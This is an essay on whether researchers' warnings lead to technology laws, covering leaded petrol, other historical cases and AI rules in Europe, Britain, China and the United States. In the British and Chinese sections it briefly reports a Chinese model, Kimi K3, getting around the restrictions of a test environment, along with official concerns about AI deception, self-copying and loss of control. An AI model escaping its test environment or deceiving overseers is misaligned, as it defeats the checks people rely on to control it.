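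The day after the fifth death, the Bureau of Mines announced that its animal tests had found little danger to the public. Several Harvard scientists thought the study inadequate. Needleman and Gee write in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that critics faulted the bureau for using too few animals and exposing them too briefly.

The two most prominent opponents of leaded petrol were Alice Hamilton of Harvard, a leading authority on lead poisoning at work, and Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale. Henderson had turned down an offer to study the additive for General Motors because he wanted more freedom. According to *The Ethyl conflict & the media*, he at first mistakenly thought the public would be exposed to undiluted tetraethyl lead, when petrol contained only about one part in a thousand. But his main argument was about slow accumulation. He predicted that lead poisoning would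 "come on so insidiously" that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed.

### A one-day inquiry

On 20 May 1925 the surgeon general brought more than 100 people from industry, labour and public health to a conference in Washington. Company representatives argued that the additive saved petrol, that all progress carried risks and that careless workers had caused the deaths. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the discovery an "apparent gift of God". Hamilton replied that even if a company could control conditions in a factory, nobody could control them across a whole country.

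She and Henderson were in the minority. Rosner and Markowitz report that most of the public health experts thought it unfair to ban the additive without definite proof of harm. Some had undisclosed interests. Emery Hayhurst, a respected Ohio health official, argued that 27 months of sales would have revealed any danger, but was also a paid consultant to the Ethyl Corporation. In a private letter he agreed that lead had no place in the human body but feared that "human progress cannot go on under such restrictions". Others were sincerely unsure, because nobody had yet studied what small doses did over many years.

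The conference did not examine alternatives, although the surgeon general had planned to discuss them. Kovarik points out that petrol containing 10 to 20% alcohol prevented knocking as well as leaded petrol did, and that a Commerce Department report printed a week before the conference described its use in about two dozen countries. Midgley had praised alcohol fuel in 1921, but by 1925 he was saying that only tetraethyl lead would work.

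The Ethyl Corporation suspended sales while a committee of leading scientists investigated, and Hamilton thought this a great advance. The committee had seven months and studied 252 people. It compared drivers and garage workers who used leaded petrol with others who did not, and included some factory workers exposed to lead dust. In January 1926 it reported "no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the petrol's distribution and use.

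A short study of working adults could not have detected slow harm to children. The committee knew its study was limited, warned that wider use and longer exposure might cause chronic disease, and urged Congress to pay for further research. Congress did not fund it, and sales resumed. Instead of setting binding rules, the Public Health Service recommended a maximum amount of lead per gallon, which the Ethyl Corporation readily accepted.

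### Forty years of company research

For the next four decades, industry paid for nearly all research on leaded petrol. Most of it came from Robert Kehoe, who ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati and was also the Ethyl Corporation's medical director. He found lead in workers who did not handle the additive, and later in Mexican farmers living far from any factory. He concluded that lead in the body was natural and harmless below a certain level. But both groups had absorbed lead from other sources, so neither was a valid baseline for people without that exposure.

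The government also helped the industry. In 1936, when at least 70% of American petrol was leaded, the Federal Trade Commission forbade competitors to tell customers that leaded petrol was dangerous.

Clair Patterson, a geochemist, challenged Kehoe. While measuring lead in rocks to work out the age of the Earth, he found that lead from the surroundings kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 he published evidence that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors had, and argued that it was probably harming them. He then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute. Kehoe and Patterson testified at Senate hearings in 1966. Senator Edmund Muskie asked Kehoe whether a substitute for lead in petrol would be desirable, and Kehoe replied that there was no evidence of a danger to public health. When Muskie asked about low doses, Patterson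 said that harm rose gradually with exposure and did not begin suddenly at some level.

### Why lead finally came out of petrol

The Clean Air Act of 1970 required carmakers to cut three pollutants other than lead by 90%. General Motors planned to do this with catalytic converters. It had sold its share of the Ethyl Corporation in 1962 and no longer profited from the lead additive in petrol. Lead ruins catalytic converters, so the EPA required lead-free petrol for new cars that had them.

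The EPA also proposed to reduce lead in all petrol to protect health, since older cars could otherwise have kept using leaded petrol for years. Bridbord and Hanson (2009), in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*, recall drafting this rule in their first full-time jobs. Other federal departments opposed it, and an oil embargo had just made petrol scarce. In October 1973 the Natural Resources Defense Council won a court order giving the EPA 30 days to decide, and the agency issued the rule on 6 December. The Ethyl Corporation and DuPont persuaded a panel of judges to strike it down, but the full appeals court restored it in 1976.

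The EPA did not base the 1973 rule on the findings of Patterson or the physician Herbert Needleman, though both became famous for their work on lead. Bridbord and Hanson thought Patterson was probably right, but they could not use his results to calculate how much lead to allow in petrol, and they feared that a successful attack on his work would bring down the rule. In his best-known study, published in 1979, Needleman measured lead in the milk teeth of more than 2,000 children and found that those with more lead had lower IQ scores. His work mattered more in the 1980s, when the industry attacked it to undermine the health case for the rules.

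Catalytic converters would have ended the use of leaded petrol even if nobody had raised its effects on health, but slowly. In 1985, a decade after carmakers began fitting converters, leaded petrol still made up 40% of sales. The EPA cut the permitted lead content sharply that year and again in January 1986. Health advocates therefore probably brought the end of leaded petrol forward by several years and kept the phase-out from depending on eng technology that could not tolerate lead. Kovarik reports that average blood lead in young children fell from 16.5 micrograms per decilitre in the mid-1970s to 3.6 by 1996.

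The 48-year delay between the conference and the rule was longer than those for steamboat boilers, car design and mine explosions. The case is evidence against the simplest form of either view, because a disaster had led to local bans and eminent scientists had campaigned, yet no federal law followed. One reason is that the dramatic deaths happened in factories, so the companies could present the danger as a problem of handling the additive. Another is that no federal agency had a clear mandate to protect the public from such hazards before 1970, as Bridbord and Hanson note. The advocates had also agreed to let an inquiry settle the matter. Once it ended, nobody had a duty to reopen the question, and the companies controlled most of the research that might have justified reopening it.

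### Nanotechnology

Nanotechnology is engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines that could copy themselves might spread out of control. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could build such machines, and Drexler later wrote that manufacturers would not need self-copying ones. Toxicologists worried about a more practical risk, that some manufactured particles might damage the lungs as asbestos does. In 2004, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering recommended regulating nanoparticles as new chemicals.

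Governments passed few laws specifically on nanotechnology, and no known disaster followed. They mostly adapted existing rules on chemicals, food and cosmetics. The nanotechnology act that the US Congress passed in 2003 mainly supported research.

If the feared harm did not come, existing rules may have been enough or the danger may have been small, so the lack of a dedicated law is not evidence that governments ignored a good warning. Nobody built the machines Drexler feared. Nanotechnology suggests that expert concern without an accident tends to produce adjustments to existing rules, although the biologists at Asilomar got much more because they stopped their own work and had a funding agency ready to act.

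### Laws that did harm

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, the best known of the Red Flag Acts, limited self-propelled road vehicles to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns. Each vehicle needed a crew of at least three, one of whom had to walk 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament was thinking of steam engines that weighed many tons, damaged roads and frightened horses. It dropped the flag in 1878 but kept the walking attendant and the speed limits until 1896, about ten years after the first petrol cars.

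By 1896 French and German firms led the car industry. Britain's Locomotive Acts probably held its own makers back, but it is hard to say by how much, because American makers also started late without a national law of this kind. Legislators were not following expert warnings when they passed the acts. In 1831 a parliamentary committee heard from engineers and concluded that steam carriages were safe, but turnpike trusts and coach operators had their own reasons to keep them off the roads.

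Barnett's example, the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, also passed easily. Computer scientists warned Congress that its ban on breaking digital locks could catch people who break them to test security. Congress added only narrow exemptions for encryption research and security testing. In 2001 the recording industry's trade association warned Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, that he might face legal action for publishing weaknesses in a system for protecting music. His team withdrew its paper but presented it a few months later. Makers of printers and garage-door openers also tried to use the act against rivals, until appeals courts ruled against them in 2004. The Librarian of Congress, who can grant temporary exemptions, did not approve a broader one for security research until 2015.

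Nuclear power is a more disputed example. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, Korzekwa (2023) blames safety oversight for a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants, and argues that restrictions on nuclear power have sometimes cost countries tens of billions of dollars and caused thousands of deaths a year. Costs rose much more gradually in France, which suggests a country can regulate reactors without making them so expensive. But France also built many reactors to a few standard designs under a state-owned utility, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of regulation.

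These cases support part of Barnett's claim that people should worry less about whether AI regulation passes than about whether it is good. Parliament passed the 1865 act and Congress passed the 1998 act without a campaign by worried researchers, and the harmful provisions lasted for decades. In 1998 a small group of experts improved the bill's exemptions, but not enough.

However, both acts had powerful supporters. Record companies and film studios wanted the copyright act, which is not safety legislation, and few British voters in 1865 owned a traction engine. With leaded petrol, some of the largest American companies opposed restrictions, and it took 48 years to get any federal rule. Writing good rules is likely to be harder than passing a law when an influential industry wants the law or the regulated technology has few defenders. Getting any law passed is the harder step when a powerful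 industry opposes it and the harm builds up slowly. Whether Barnett's advice holds for AI therefore depends on how hard AI companies fight regulation and how visible the early harm is.

### Attempts to count cases

In *Efficacy of AI Activism: Have We Ever Said No?*, Harrison (2023) examines whether protest has helped to restrain technologies that resemble AI. The study covers geoengineering, nuclear weapons, fossil fuels, nuclear power, CFCs and genetically modified crops. Harrison estimated how much protest raised the probability of each outcome, a comparison missing from Barnett's forecast.

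| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a geoengineering experiment | 30–60 |
| Cancellation of SPICE, another geoengineering experiment | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| President Reagan moves towards a nuclear freeze | 20–40 |
| Nuclear arms treaties that followed | 5–15 |
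| Stronger British climate policies, 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany phases out nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs, late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international CFC rules from 1990 | 1–10 |
| Europe stops approving genetically modified crops | 30–50 |

Even on Harrison's figures, protest was seldom decisive, since only two of the 11 ranges go above 50 points. The estimates for treaties are among the lowest. They also measure whether something happened, not when, so they can miss effects on timing, such as the roughly 12-year American lead in removing CFCs from spray cans.

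Harrison's ranges are personal judgements made after two to five hours of research on each technology, and Harrison warns that the interpretations may be wrong. Harrison also disclosed having taken part in AI protests. The highest estimate for geoengineering rests mainly on timing, because Harvard's advisory committee halted the SCoPEx test about a month after Swedish environmental groups and the Saami Council objected in a letter. Harrison dates the letter to February 2022, a year too late.

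A bigger problem is that Harrison looked for technologies that had attracted protest and that people had restrained. An American supersonic airliner lost its government funding in 1971, but Harrison left it out because technical problems and rising costs may have mattered more than the protests. One clear example proves that societies sometimes say no to a technology, so this sample can answer the question in the subtitle. But it can't show how often protest works, because it leaves out protests that failed. It also doesn't measure the effect of expert warnings, since many scientists disagreed with the campaigners against modified crops and nuclear power.

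*Incentivized technologies not pursued* is one of several collections compiled by AI Impacts, the research group that published Korzekwa's article. It lists cases in which someone gave up a valuable technology because of concerns about harm to others. The group investigated geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers to test vaccines. It lists 11 more cases as plausible but uninvestigated, including nanotechnology, airships and dietary restrictions. According to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching earlier work, then chose promising ones. They did not compile a matching list of technologies that people adopted despite warnings, such as leaded petrol.

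Korzekwa draws some tentative lessons, including that scientists have most influence early in a technology's development and that regulators get more blame for approving something harmful than for blocking something useful. Korzekwa also admits to being less confident than the article sounds, and is mainly unsure whether anyone was strongly tempted in these cases, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever paid for the technology.

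AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) covers 12 events or kinds of event that activists used to argue for new policies, such as the Chernobyl disaster and the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left black men with syphilis untreated. It links ten of them to some change in policy or official practice. People remember some of these events partly for the policies that followed, so ten in 12 is not a success rate. The group admits that it did not read some of its sources thoroughly. It credits the ozone hole with the Vienna Convention, but governments had signed the convention before British scientists reported the hole.

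Another collection is closer to the situation of people who worry about AI before a disaster. For AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016), researchers looked for efforts against a new kind of danger that began at least 15 years ahead of it, while most leading scientists were unconcerned. They found four reasonable matches, all about nuclear weapons and three involving Leo Szilard. One was the 1939 letter in which Szilard and Albert Einstein urged President Roosevelt to pursue an atomic bomb before Germany built one. That warning encouraged the development of the weapon. The page assesses how well each case fits the criteria but not whether the effort worked, and four cases about one technology could not give a success rate.

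The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), which includes Needleman and Gee's history of leaded petrol, has the opposite bias. It concentrates on cases where governments ignored early warnings that proved right, so it makes warnings look more reliable and governments slower than they usually are. To correct for this, its editors included a chapter by Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner, who examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that regulators had acted on a mistaken warning in only four. Many of the others were real risks, were still uncertain or had never led to regulation.

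A fairer count would include every serious warning that scientists made in some past period, whether or not it proved right, and record whether a law followed. None of these researchers chose their cases that way, so their collections help to explain how warnings succeed or fail but can't show how often they do.

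## How far did worried researchers shape AI rules in Europe, Britain and China?

The European Union, Britain and China had to respond to the same wave of AI models, but researchers who feared a catastrophe had different access to each government. In Brussels they lobbied on a bill that already existed. In London people who shared their fears advised the prime minister. In Beijing foreign campaigners had almost no access, but some of China's own leading scientists sat on government committees. A commenter on Barnett's essay suggested comparing the three, which gives some idea of what each government would have done without the worried researchers. The comparison is imperfect because officials in all three places read one another's rules.

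### Europe's proposal of 2021

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) calls it a bold attempt to impose safety requirements on AI systems that might pose a high risk of harm. The Commission modelled it on European product safety law, which requires manufacturers to show that products such as lifts and toys are safe for their intended purpose, and added protections for fundamental rights. The proposal placed strict duties on software for screening job applicants and almost none on spam filters.

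Researchers worried about catastrophe took some part at this stage. The Future of Life Institute says it sent feedback on an earlier Commission paper and published an open letter from leading European AI researchers. But the proposal contained little that the worried researchers in particular had wanted. The Commission had regulated products in this way for decades, and it would very probably have proposed a similar law without them. The passage of the original AI Act is therefore good evidence for the default view.

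### Who asked for rules on general-purpose models?

A law based on intended purposes does not fit a model that can write essays, computer code and medical advice. Uuk (2026) writes in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters* that the Future of Life Institute and others pointed out this gap in August 2021. Risto Uuk works for the institute and helped shape the provisions that filled the gap, so he has a reason to emphasise its role. But the law firm Taylor Wessing (2023) also dates the first calls for such provisions to that month.

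Governments at first moved towards exempting general-purpose AI. In November 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the EU's Council of member states, proposed an article that would have left these systems outside the act unless someone combined them with a high-risk application. Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021) describes the article as an exemption, which is more accurate than Uuk's reading of it as an early sign that the systems needed rules of their own. France took over the chair in 2022 and proposed duties for the systems' developers instead.

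The Future of Life Institute's arguments from this period hardly mention catastrophe. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) warned that one flaw in a large model could spread to hundreds of products, and gave the example of a model biased against Muslims. It also argued that small European firms could not check an American company's model themselves. That October, Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) reported a joint letter from the institute and digital rights groups such as Access Now. Software companies were lobbying against them, and their trade association, BSA, objected that the act would regulate a whole technology instead of its risky uses.

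The institute probably borrowed Slovenia's wording to argue for the opposite policy. Its proposed definition of a general-purpose system has almost the same list of examples as Slovenia's article, from image recognition to translation, but Slovenia's text came out six months earlier. Searching for copied text would therefore be a misleading way to measure the institute's influence.

The member states agreed their position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT appeared. The position already placed some obligations on the developers of general-purpose systems, though it left the details for later. ChatGPT therefore cannot explain why governments first accepted such duties. The institute, the digital rights groups and the French government are more likely explanations, but the record doesn't show how much each contributed.

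ChatGPT did change the later course of the AI Act. Gabriele Mazzini, the act's main drafter at the Commission, blames it for "enormous time pressure" and "apocalyptic scenarios", according to Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?*. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a pause in AI development. A dozen members of the European Parliament working on the act replied in April that parts of the letter were alarmist but that they agreed with its core message, and they promised rules tailored to very powerful models. In June Parliament voted for a separate set of rules for what it called foundation models.

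That reply is unusually direct evidence that a campaign reached the people drafting a law. But researchers who thought talk of extinction was a distraction also wanted the law to cover general-purpose models. The Mozilla Foundation quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, which studies AI's present-day harms, calling for "more scrutiny, not less" of large models. With ChatGPT in the news and these groups lobbying, Parliament would probably have adopted some duties on documentation and copyright even without that campaign.

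The worried researchers' influence is easier to see in the rules for models with "systemic risk". The final act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations poses such a risk. Developers of these models must evaluate them, attack them to find weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect them against theft. The act's preamble lists risks legislators had in mind, including help with chemical and biological weapons, models that copy themselves, and loss of human control. The digital rights groups had not campaigned about self-copying models. By July 2023 the institute had changed its emphasis, and *FLI Position Paper* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023) opened with AI pioneers' warnings about safety.

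According to NEWS.am's summary of a Politico report, the institute influenced some of the act's most controversial elements, and Google and Microsoft ended up on the losing side. Some of those who credited the institute with this influence also disliked it, so they may have exaggerated.

### What lobbying removed and what it left

In November 2023, with negotiations almost over, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct instead. France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, two start-ups building such models, had lobbied against the rules. They had an advantage over American companies in lobbying because ministers saw them as Europe's chance to compete. According to JD Supra, the three governments also argued that stricter rules for large foreign firms might backfire by making customers trust those firms' products more.

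The December compromise kept binding rules but made most of them light. Every developer must document its model, inform the companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Parliament had wanted all foundation model developers to test for and reduce serious dangers, but the compromise requires this only for models with systemic risk. It also left out the Future of Life Institute's 2022 proposal that an outside body assess each general-purpose system before sale.

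The lobbying mainly weakened the general duties that digital rights groups wanted. The rules that mattered most to people worried about catastrophe, those for the most powerful models, stayed largely intact. One reason is that few European companies expected to train models that large soon.

Legislators left much of the detail to a code of practice. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the worried researchers, chaired one of the groups that worked on safety. He thus helped write the instructions for complying with a law, and outsiders usually get no closer to the drafting than that. Nearly a thousand participants commented. Under the code, published on 10 July 2025, developers of the most capable models should assess four risks in particular: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological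 and nuclear weapons.

The code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are law, so a company that does not sign must show some other way that it complies. More than 20 companies signed, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, order a model's withdrawal and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover.

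Pressure to weaken the act has fallen mainly on the rules for high-risk uses, the part that owed least to worried researchers. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing those rules. Talks on the delay broke down in spring 2026 over machinery and medical devices, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #101*. The enforcement date for general-purpose models stayed the same. This doesn't mean that the general-purpose rules are more durable, since they mostly affect a few foreign companies, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of European manufacturers. The Commission has also had little time to use its new powers. But the act created an AI Office with more than 125 staff and a panel of 60 independent scientists who can alert it to new dangers, so some researchers no longer have to campaign from outside.

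### Britain's summit and its missing bill

In about seven months, Britain went from having no plan for frontier AI to hosting a world summit on it. On 29 March 2023 the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and proposed no new law. ChatGPT had been out for four months by then, so its release had not been enough to change the government's approach.

On 24 May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and his office then acknowledged that AI might pose an existential threat. On 7 June, a week after those company heads and many scientists had signed the statement on extinction, he announced the summit. He chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a £100 million taskforce on advanced models. Hogarth had published an essay in the *Financial Times* in April calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI". Matt Clifford,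 another investor, helped organise the summit as Sunak's representative. Bengio and Paul Christiano, an American AI safety researcher, joined the taskforce's advisory board.

The white paper records what ministers intended before these meetings, much as the May–Johnson bill recorded the War Department's plans for atomic energy. The change of policy so soon after the meetings is strong evidence that worried researchers and company heads influenced the government. Sunak also wanted Britain to have a leading role in technology after leaving the EU. That could explain why he wanted an AI summit, but not why it focused on catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

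At Bletchley Park that November, China joined 28 other parties, including the United States and the EU, in signing a declaration on those risks. Sheehan (2024) points out in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing* that the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone. Britain also commissioned an international scientific report led by Bengio and turned Hogarth's taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. The institute was the first government body of its kind, and the United States soon founded another.

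The institute tests models that companies choose to share, but it has no legal power to demand access or stop a release. Its findings still matter to governments elsewhere. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of one of its test environments, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). As with the ozone hole, people learned of this only because someone had set up the means to detect it.

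Sunak said before the summit that he would not rush to regulate. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and won the election of July 2024. The new government repeated the promise in its first legislative programme but did not include a bill. Ministers then postponed the bill several times and had not published one by the end of 2025. By then they were seeking investment from AI companies and were reluctant to regulate more strictly than the United States.

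Of the three governments, Britain's gave worried researchers the most direct access to its leader, but it has the least AI law. The researchers persuaded a prime minister to spend money and call a meeting, both of which he could do without Parliament.

### China's early rules

China regulated AI before Europe did. The Cyberspace Administration, China's main internet regulator, worked with other ministries to issue three sets of binding rules in two years.

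| Subject | Draft | Issued | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation algorithms | 27 August 2021 | 31 December 2021 | 1 March 2022 |
| Synthetic media ("deep synthesis") | 28 January 2022 | 25 November 2022 | 10 January 2023 |
| Generative AI | 11 April 2023 | 10 July 2023 | 15 August 2023 |

China regulated AI mainly to control information. *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations* (Sheehan, 2024) links the rules on recommendation algorithms to the news app Toutiao, whose software chose stories for each reader and so weakened the Communist Party's control over what people read. Popular face-swap videos prompted the rules on synthetic media. Companies must label generated content and keep it from harming "the nation's image". Developers had to carry out safety assessments, but the Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, and the assessments mainly covered politically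 sensitive content.

These rules are binding, but most of them are not safety legislation. One exception is a rule that protects delivery workers. In 2020 a magazine article, drawing on research by Chinese sociologists, described how delivery apps endangered riders by setting impossible schedules. The article caused a public outcry, and within a year the draft rules required companies to protect workers whose hours an algorithm sets. Sheehan finds that academics, journalists and companies influenced the details of the rules throughout. Technology firms persuaded officials to replace "deepfakes" with the blander term "deep synthesis".

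China therefore supports the default view on whether governments will regulate AI at all, because its rules did not depend on anyone who feared human extinction. The rules also show that a government can regulate AI extensively without addressing that fear.

### Chinese scientists and loss of control

Some Chinese scientists did have that fear. In 2021 Gao Wen, the head of a large AI laboratory, co-wrote a paper on AI that could improve itself until it far surpassed humans. He and his co-authors expected a catastrophe unless people developed countermeasures. Gao sits on high-level advisory bodies and has lectured the Politburo on AI. In September 2021 a committee advising the science ministry, chaired by the policy scholar Xue Lan, published ethical norms that included keeping AI "always under human control".

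Neither document had an obvious effect on the rules of 2021 and 2022. After ChatGPT appeared, scientists spoke out more often. Andrew Yao, perhaps China's most respected computer scientist, wrote a paper with Xue, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton that warned of extinction. In October 2023 President Xi Jinping used the committee's phrase about human control in a statement of principles for the world's governments. In July 2024 the party leadership called for a system to supervise AI safety, listing it near food safety and protection against biological hazards.

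The regulator's guidance, which is not law, has since become more explicit. In September 2024 a framework issued under its direction said that future AI might copy itself, seek power and compete with humans for control. The 2025 version added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. According to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us*, the 2026 version noted that AI was increasingly capable of deception. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes growing concern in China about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

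The strongest statement so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance*, Qing Yuan (2026) wrote that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. Qing warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival, and called for laws, monitoring and emergency plans to keep AI under human control. Eleven days later, the journal published a shorter article on its website with the same warning.

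The warning is one sentence in a long essay mostly about international cooperation, poorer countries' lack of computing power and American export controls. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Sheehan considers the warning the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs also cautions that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy, and that Qing did not call for slowing down.

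### Experts or events?

The evidence that Chinese experts influenced official language is fairly good. Xue's committee wrote about human control two years before Xi did. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) notes that Xue and Yao help lead the AI safety institute China founded in February 2025. Sheehan says academics have a stronger voice in Chinese policy than in American policy, where company executives often dominate. But the phrase about human control is general, and party leaders had long asked for AI to be "controllable", by which they seem to have meant controllable by the Chinese state.

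Events better explain the timing. Gao's warning had little visible effect until ChatGPT came out, and officials became more specific in 2026 as models grew more capable. In May the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. They named "operational loss of control" as a risk. On 1 September a senior official at the regulator, Wang Lihong, called for particular vigilance against models that break out of test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. China is now drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. Qing also cited AI-assisted attacks on cities' water and power systems that year.

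American campaigners have probably had little direct influence in China. CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that when the heads of American AI companies called for slower development in September 2026, *China Daily* called this a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the foreign ministry complained of fearmongering. In an essay published the same week, Chen Yixin, the state security minister, put threats to social stability first and did not mention extinction, as Thorbecke observes in *AI armageddon looks different from China*. Foreign scientists have had more influence indirectly, through papers and meetings with Chinese colleagues such as Yao.

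It is too early to say what any of this will contribute to a statute. China revised its Cybersecurity Law to cover AI ethics and risk monitoring from January 2026, but it has no general AI law. The cabinet included one in its plans for 2023 and 2024 and left it out in 2025. MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the cabinet again planned to speed up comprehensive legislation. On 3 November an official at the state planning agency repeated the aim and promised safety standards covering an AI system's whole life, according to Caixin's *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation* (2026). DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* describes China's habit of delaying sweeping laws until problems become highly visible, which suggests that a serious incident may affect the timing more than further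 warnings would.

### Which rules needed worried researchers?

Governments did not need warnings of catastrophe to regulate particular uses of AI and content published using it. Europe's duties for high-risk uses came from product safety and human rights law. China's labelling requirements and register of algorithms came from censorship, and its protections for delivery workers came from the work of journalists and sociologists.

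In Europe, Britain and China, rules that treat the model itself as a possible danger, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and measures against loss of control, appeared only after worried researchers had proposed them. Those researchers usually served as advisers or drafters. The timing is weaker evidence of their influence than it looks, because highly capable models also came later than the recommendation algorithms and face-swapping apps that earlier rules covered. Governments might have thought of testing such models anyway once they had seen them.

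Rules on cyberattacks would probably have come without AI researchers, because Chen's ministry worries about American models that can attack infrastructure, and security services have always cared about such attacks. Rules on loss of control are harder to explain without those researchers. Xue's committee and Gao were writing about the danger in 2021, before any model had broken out of a test environment, and no existing ministry was responsible for it.

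Access to leaders did not determine who got a law. The researchers who advised Sunak had no existing bill to add to, and they got an institute rather than a law. Those in Brussels added to a bill that was already in progress, as the supporters of drug safety reviews had done in 1938.

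## How far did worried researchers shape AI law in the United States?

Unlike their colleagues in Brussels, American researchers who feared a catastrophe had no pending bill to amend at the federal level. They first advised the White House and then took their proposals to state legislatures. Most of the resulting measures went through several drafts, which show what the researchers asked for and what legislators later removed.

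### Biden's executive order

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 covered discrimination, workers' rights, privacy, visas for AI specialists and much else. Most of this followed from the administration's earlier Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, but a few provisions had a different origin. One required anyone training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to tell the government, explain how they protected the model from theft and share safety test results. Another called for American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. A third called for federally funded scientists to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that checked orders for dangerous sequences.

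People worried about catastrophe had already proposed measures like these. In April 2023 the Future of Life Institute recommended controls on access to large amounts of computing power and measures to prevent model leaks. That July, a paper led by Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed reporting duties for frontier developers and gave 10²⁶ operations as an example threshold. The matching number is weaker evidence of influence than a copied paragraph, because officials who wanted a round figure above the largest existing models could have picked it themselves. But Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND, a research organisation that often advises the government, had helped draft the reporting duties.

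The advocates therefore probably had a large effect on this part of the order, as a commenter on Barnett's essay argued, but a smaller effect on Biden's decision to issue it.

Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, after less than 15 months. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent reporting rule the previous September but never finished it. The federal AI Safety Institute continued under a new name, and the 10²⁶ threshold reappeared in later state laws.

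### SB 1047 and the veto

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the first major American bill on catastrophic risk from AI. In *Scaling Laws* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and Wiener, 2025), a podcast interview, he recalled that people who worked at AI companies or had founded start-ups asked him to discuss AI safety. At a series of dinners and salons, they told him they worried about relying on companies' voluntary pledges. He said the first version of the bill resulted from those conversations. Opponents had accused him of listening to only one side, so he had reason to play the meetings down. That makes his account good evidence that the bill would not have existed without worried researchers.

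In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside organisation that backs it and often helps write it. The California Senate Judiciary Committee named three for SB 1047: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice, and Economic Security California Action. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that supported the bill, Economic Security's contribution was CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who could not afford their own.

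Senator Scott Wiener published an outline of the legislation in September 2023 as a separate bill, SB 294, which his office described as a way to invite feedback. He says he sent it to venture capitalists and technology executives and heard almost nothing back. He introduced the full bill in February 2024, and it became a national controversy only after the state Senate passed it in May by 32 votes to 1.

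Prominent researchers took opposite sides on SB 1047. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill. Andrew Ng, Stanford's Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, opposed it. According to Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill*, Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed it. Barnett had expected governments to act partly because they rely on well-informed experts, but in this case those experts gave legislators contradictory advice.

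Wiener made large concessions. An early version of his bill also covered models below the computing threshold if they were likely to perform as well as those above it. He dropped that clause by the summer, under what *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* calls political pressure. In August, according to Tech Policy Press, he also gave up a proposed state regulator, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm had occurred. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" to prevent disasters, instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that none would happen. The Transparency Coalition, which had admired the original bill, complained in Tech Policy Press that lobbyists had made it too weak to hold the industry in check.

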